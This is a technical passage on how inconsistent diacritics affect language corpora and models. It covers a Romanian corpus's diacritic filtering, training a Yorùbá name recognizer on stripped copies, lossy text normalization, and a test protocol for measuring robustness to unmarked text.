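Neurograf shows how hard it is to deal with inconsistent marks in a large corpus. Its training text has 92.4 billion words from nine sources, and 89% of the words come from the web. For each block of text, usually a web page or document, Rotaru calculated a simple index:

index = letters with diacritics ÷ all letters

*Municipiul București este împărțit administrativ în șase sectoare* ("Bucharest is divided administratively into six sectors") has 6 such letters out of 58, so its index is 0.10. Rotaru treated blocks below 0.005, or one marked letter in 200, as having essentially no diacritics. The share given earlier for the whole corpus, 20.8%, uses this limit, and it rises to 26.0% with a limit of 0.02.

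The index measures how often diacritics occur, not whether they are correct. Books average about 0.09 and Wikipedia about 0.06, although both are carefully edited. The correct sentence *Ana are mere* ("Ana has apples") has an index of 0. Blocks with an index between 0.01 and 0.03 had more distinct words than fully marked ones, whereas merging would reduce the number. Rotaru suspects that many of these blocks contain English words and brand names, which lower the index even when all the Romanian words are spelled correctly. No single cut-off therefore identifies the text that needs repair.

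Counting distinct words doesn't identify it either. Longer texts contain more distinct words, so Rotaru first modelled this growth with Heaps' law:

V = K × N^α

Here *N* is the number of words in a text, *V* is the number of distinct words, and *K* and α are constants fitted to each source. For the largest web source, α is 0.755, so a text twice as long has about 1.7 times as many distinct words. The loss of 2.4% to 5% reported earlier comes from comparing blocks with the law's prediction for their length. That loss is at most 0.3 times the normal variation between blocks from the same source, so it is visible across a corpus but not in a single document.

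### What Neurograf did about it

Rotaru corrected the encoding by replacing *ş* and *ţ*, which have a cedilla, with the Romanian *ș* and *ț*, which have a comma. The project did not try to restore missing diacritics. It filtered one web collection very strictly and repeated some of the better sources during training.

The filter kept a line only if it looked like a complete sentence of at least 40 characters and contained all of *ă*, *â*, *î*, *ș* and *ț*. This removed all the unmarked text, but also a lot of good Romanian. The sentence about Bucharest would fail because it has no *â*, even though it has a higher proportion of diacritics than the average book. The filtered collection contained 7.5 billion words, about 8% of the corpus.

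Repeating good sources barely reduced the share of unmarked text, which fell from 20.77% to 20.56% when the models saw Wikipedia ten times and court and parliamentary texts three times. Wikipedia makes up 0.03% of the corpus, and raising it to 3% would take about 100 repetitions. Rotaru cites research in which repetition clearly harmed models after about 16 repetitions. The paper concludes that better filtering of the web text would help more.

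Rotaru did not train a second set of models on a cleaner corpus, so the effect of one on accuracy is unknown. Strict filtering should help a model write correct Romanian. But it also removes examples of the text without diacritics that users type, and a model trained without such examples may handle that text badly.

### Training on marked and stripped copies

A developer can give a model both kinds of text by making a stripped copy of marked training data. Adebambo did this for the Yorùbá name recognizer discussed earlier, using the Yorùbá part of MasakhaNER 2.0, a public collection of texts in African languages with labelled names and dates. The recipe has five steps:

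1. Start with marked sentences in which every word has a label. *B* stands for the first word of a name or date, *I* for a later word in it, and *O* for everything else.
2. Copy the training sentences, decompose the letters with NFD, and delete the combining marks.
3. Keep the labels and combine the two sets, so that half of the sentences are marked and half are stripped.
4. Tokenize the stripped sentences afresh, because their words split differently. Each word's label goes on its first token, and training ignores the other tokens.
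5. Train all of XLM-R's parameters on the combined set for five passes, with a batch size of 8, a weight decay of 0.01 and a learning rate that starts at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and falls steadily.

For example, *Kólá ra ọkọ̀* ("Kólá bought a car") has one name followed by two words labeled *O*. The copy without diacritics, *Kola ra oko*, has the same labels. It no longer shows whether Kólá bought a car or a farm, but that doesn't matter for finding the name.

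| Training | F1, marked test | F1, stripped test | F1, English words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked text only | 0.832 | 0.584 | 0.834 |
| Marked and stripped copies | 0.854 | 0.842 | 0.857 |
| Marked text only, with LoRA | 0.710 | 0.544 | 0.723 |

LoRA needs less compute because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. It did worse on all three tests, and Adebambo does not report combining it with stripped copies.

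Along with the gain on stripped text, F1 on marked text rose by 0.022. This rise may have little to do with diacritics, because five passes over twice as many sentences also means twice as much training. Adebambo could check this by training another model on two identical copies of the marked text. Each result also comes from a single run, so a difference of 0.02 could be chance.

The test favours the method in one respect, because the same program stripped the marks from both the training and test sentences. Real users often type some marks and leave out others, or invent spellings. Adding partly marked copies to the training data might help with inconsistent marking, but examples of invented spellings would have to come from real messages.

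A guard model for Bangla gave similar results in an earlier section: pooling three written forms kept its scores high in all of them.

### When the label depends on the marks

Some stripped copies will be identical but have contradictory labels. Suppose a Vietnamese classifier detects threats, and its training data contains *Tôi muốn bán bàn* ("I want to sell a table") 95 times and the sentence for "I want to shoot you" five times. All 100 stripped copies read *toi muon ban ban*. If nothing else in the data separates them, standard training pushes the model towards a 5% probability of a threat, which is the right estimate for the unmarked sentence.

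The main advantage of adding stripped copies instead of replacing the originals is that the model can still learn from the marked copies that one sentence is harmless and the other is a threat. If the developer had stripped all the text, the model would give the 5% estimate even to people who typed every mark.

For a model that writes text, the developer should remove diacritics only from the user's side of each training example. If the answers also lack them, the model will learn to write without them.

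Mixed data causes another problem for such models, because a letter without a mark may really have none, or its mark may have been left out. In fully marked Yorùbá, a vowel without an accent has a mid tone, but in unmarked text it could have any tone. *Constrained CTC Decoding for Efficient Diacritic Restoration* proposes training Arabic speech recognizers with one label for letters that really have no mark and another for letters whose mark is unknown. In use, the software forbids the "unknown" label, so the recognizer has to decide whether each letter has a mark and which one. The paper predicts that this will stop unmarked training data from making the output sparsely marked.

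### Reversible and lossy changes

Any change to a text, including romanization, is reversible if a program can recover the original from the result alone, and lossy if two different originals can give the same result.

| Change | Recoverable from the result alone? | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script to Buckwalter | yes | nothing |
| Any encoding to NFC | no | which of several identical-looking encodings the writer used |
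| Romanian *ş* to *ș* | no | the correct spelling of Turkish names such as *Beşiktaş* |
| NFKC | no | distinctions such as 2⁵ and 25 |
| Stripping | no | tones, vowels and sometimes whole word distinctions |

NFC is lossy in this strict sense, but what it loses rarely matters to a reader. A developer can look for more serious losses by counting the distinct words in a corpus before and after a normalization step. If the count falls, the step has merged some spellings, and a native speaker can check whether they were different words. An unchanged count is less informative, because new text may contain pairs of spellings that the corpus lacks and the step would merge.

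Zaghouani (2026), in *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, recommends that people who build collections of dialect texts keep the original text, the normalized text and a record of how one became the other. The paper reports no experiments. For each normalization rule, the record should state what changed, whether the change is reversible, and the linguistic reason for it. For example, standardizing the spelling of the Gulf Arabic form *chinna* turns it into *kinna*. The record marks the rule "ch → k" as lossy and notes that *ch* reflects the local pronunciation. A program could not tell from *kinna* alone that the writer had used *ch*, but it can look up the original.

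The record should also link positions in the original text to those in the stripped text. In NFC, *ọkọ̀* has four code points and *oko* has three, so stripping the marks moves every later word in the sentence one position earlier. Without the link, a program that finds a name in the stripped text might highlight the wrong letters in the original.

Keeping both the original and the stripped text settles part of the dispute over stripping. A search engine can match queries against the stripped text and display the original. A team can also give one model stripped input and another marked input, and change that choice later. A team that keeps only the stripped text has to guess the missing marks if it wants to restore them.

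### A test that a developer could run

A developer who wants to know how a system copes with different written forms could test it in five steps:

1. Collect marked texts from the system's real use and make matched versions of each: the other common encodings, a stripped version, a partly marked one and, where people use it, a romanized one. Change only one thing at a time and keep the instructions the same. Tran's *perturber* is useful here because it makes one change per call and always gives the same output for the same settings. It includes functions for removing and adding diacritics. Native speakers should type the romanized versions themselves.
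2. Have native speakers check that the marks in the original are correct, that the other versions look like something people would type, and that the expected answer still makes sense. Tran used a language model to check whether changes preserved meaning, but a model that misreads unmarked Yorùbá can't judge it reliably. Zaghouani suggests recording disagreements between reviewers as evidence of variation, instead of treating them all as errors.
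3. Ask other native speakers to do the task, giving each person only one version of a text. Their accuracy on the stripped texts is a practical ceiling for the system, because it shows how much a competent reader can recover from context. It is not an absolute limit, since people also make careless mistakes.
4. Run the system on every version with the same settings, and run the originals twice. Any answers that differ between the two identical runs show how much the system varies by itself.
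5. Compare the answers text by text, counting those that went from right to wrong and those that went from wrong to right.

Suppose a test with 1,000 questions gives these invented results:

| | Accuracy, marked (%) | Accuracy, stripped (%) | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 97 | 93 | 4 |
| System | 90 | 80 | 10 |

The native speakers lost 4 points, presumably because some stripped questions were ambiguous. The system lost 6 points more than they did, which suggests it has trouble with the unfamiliar spelling. Training on stripped copies might recover those 6 points. To recover the other 4, the system would probably need more context or clarification from the user.

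If 130 of the system's answers went from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, accuracy fell by 10 points but 16% of the questions changed between right and wrong. Adebambo mentions McNemar's test as a way to check whether such a difference could be chance. With *b* answers that became wrong and *c* that became right, it calculates

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

A result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The result here is 100² ÷ 160, or 62.5, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the counts of changed answers were 45 and 30 instead, accuracy would fall by 1.5 points and the result would be only 3.0. The developer would then need more questions to tell whether stripping had lowered accuracy, even though 75 users would have received an answer that depended on how they typed.
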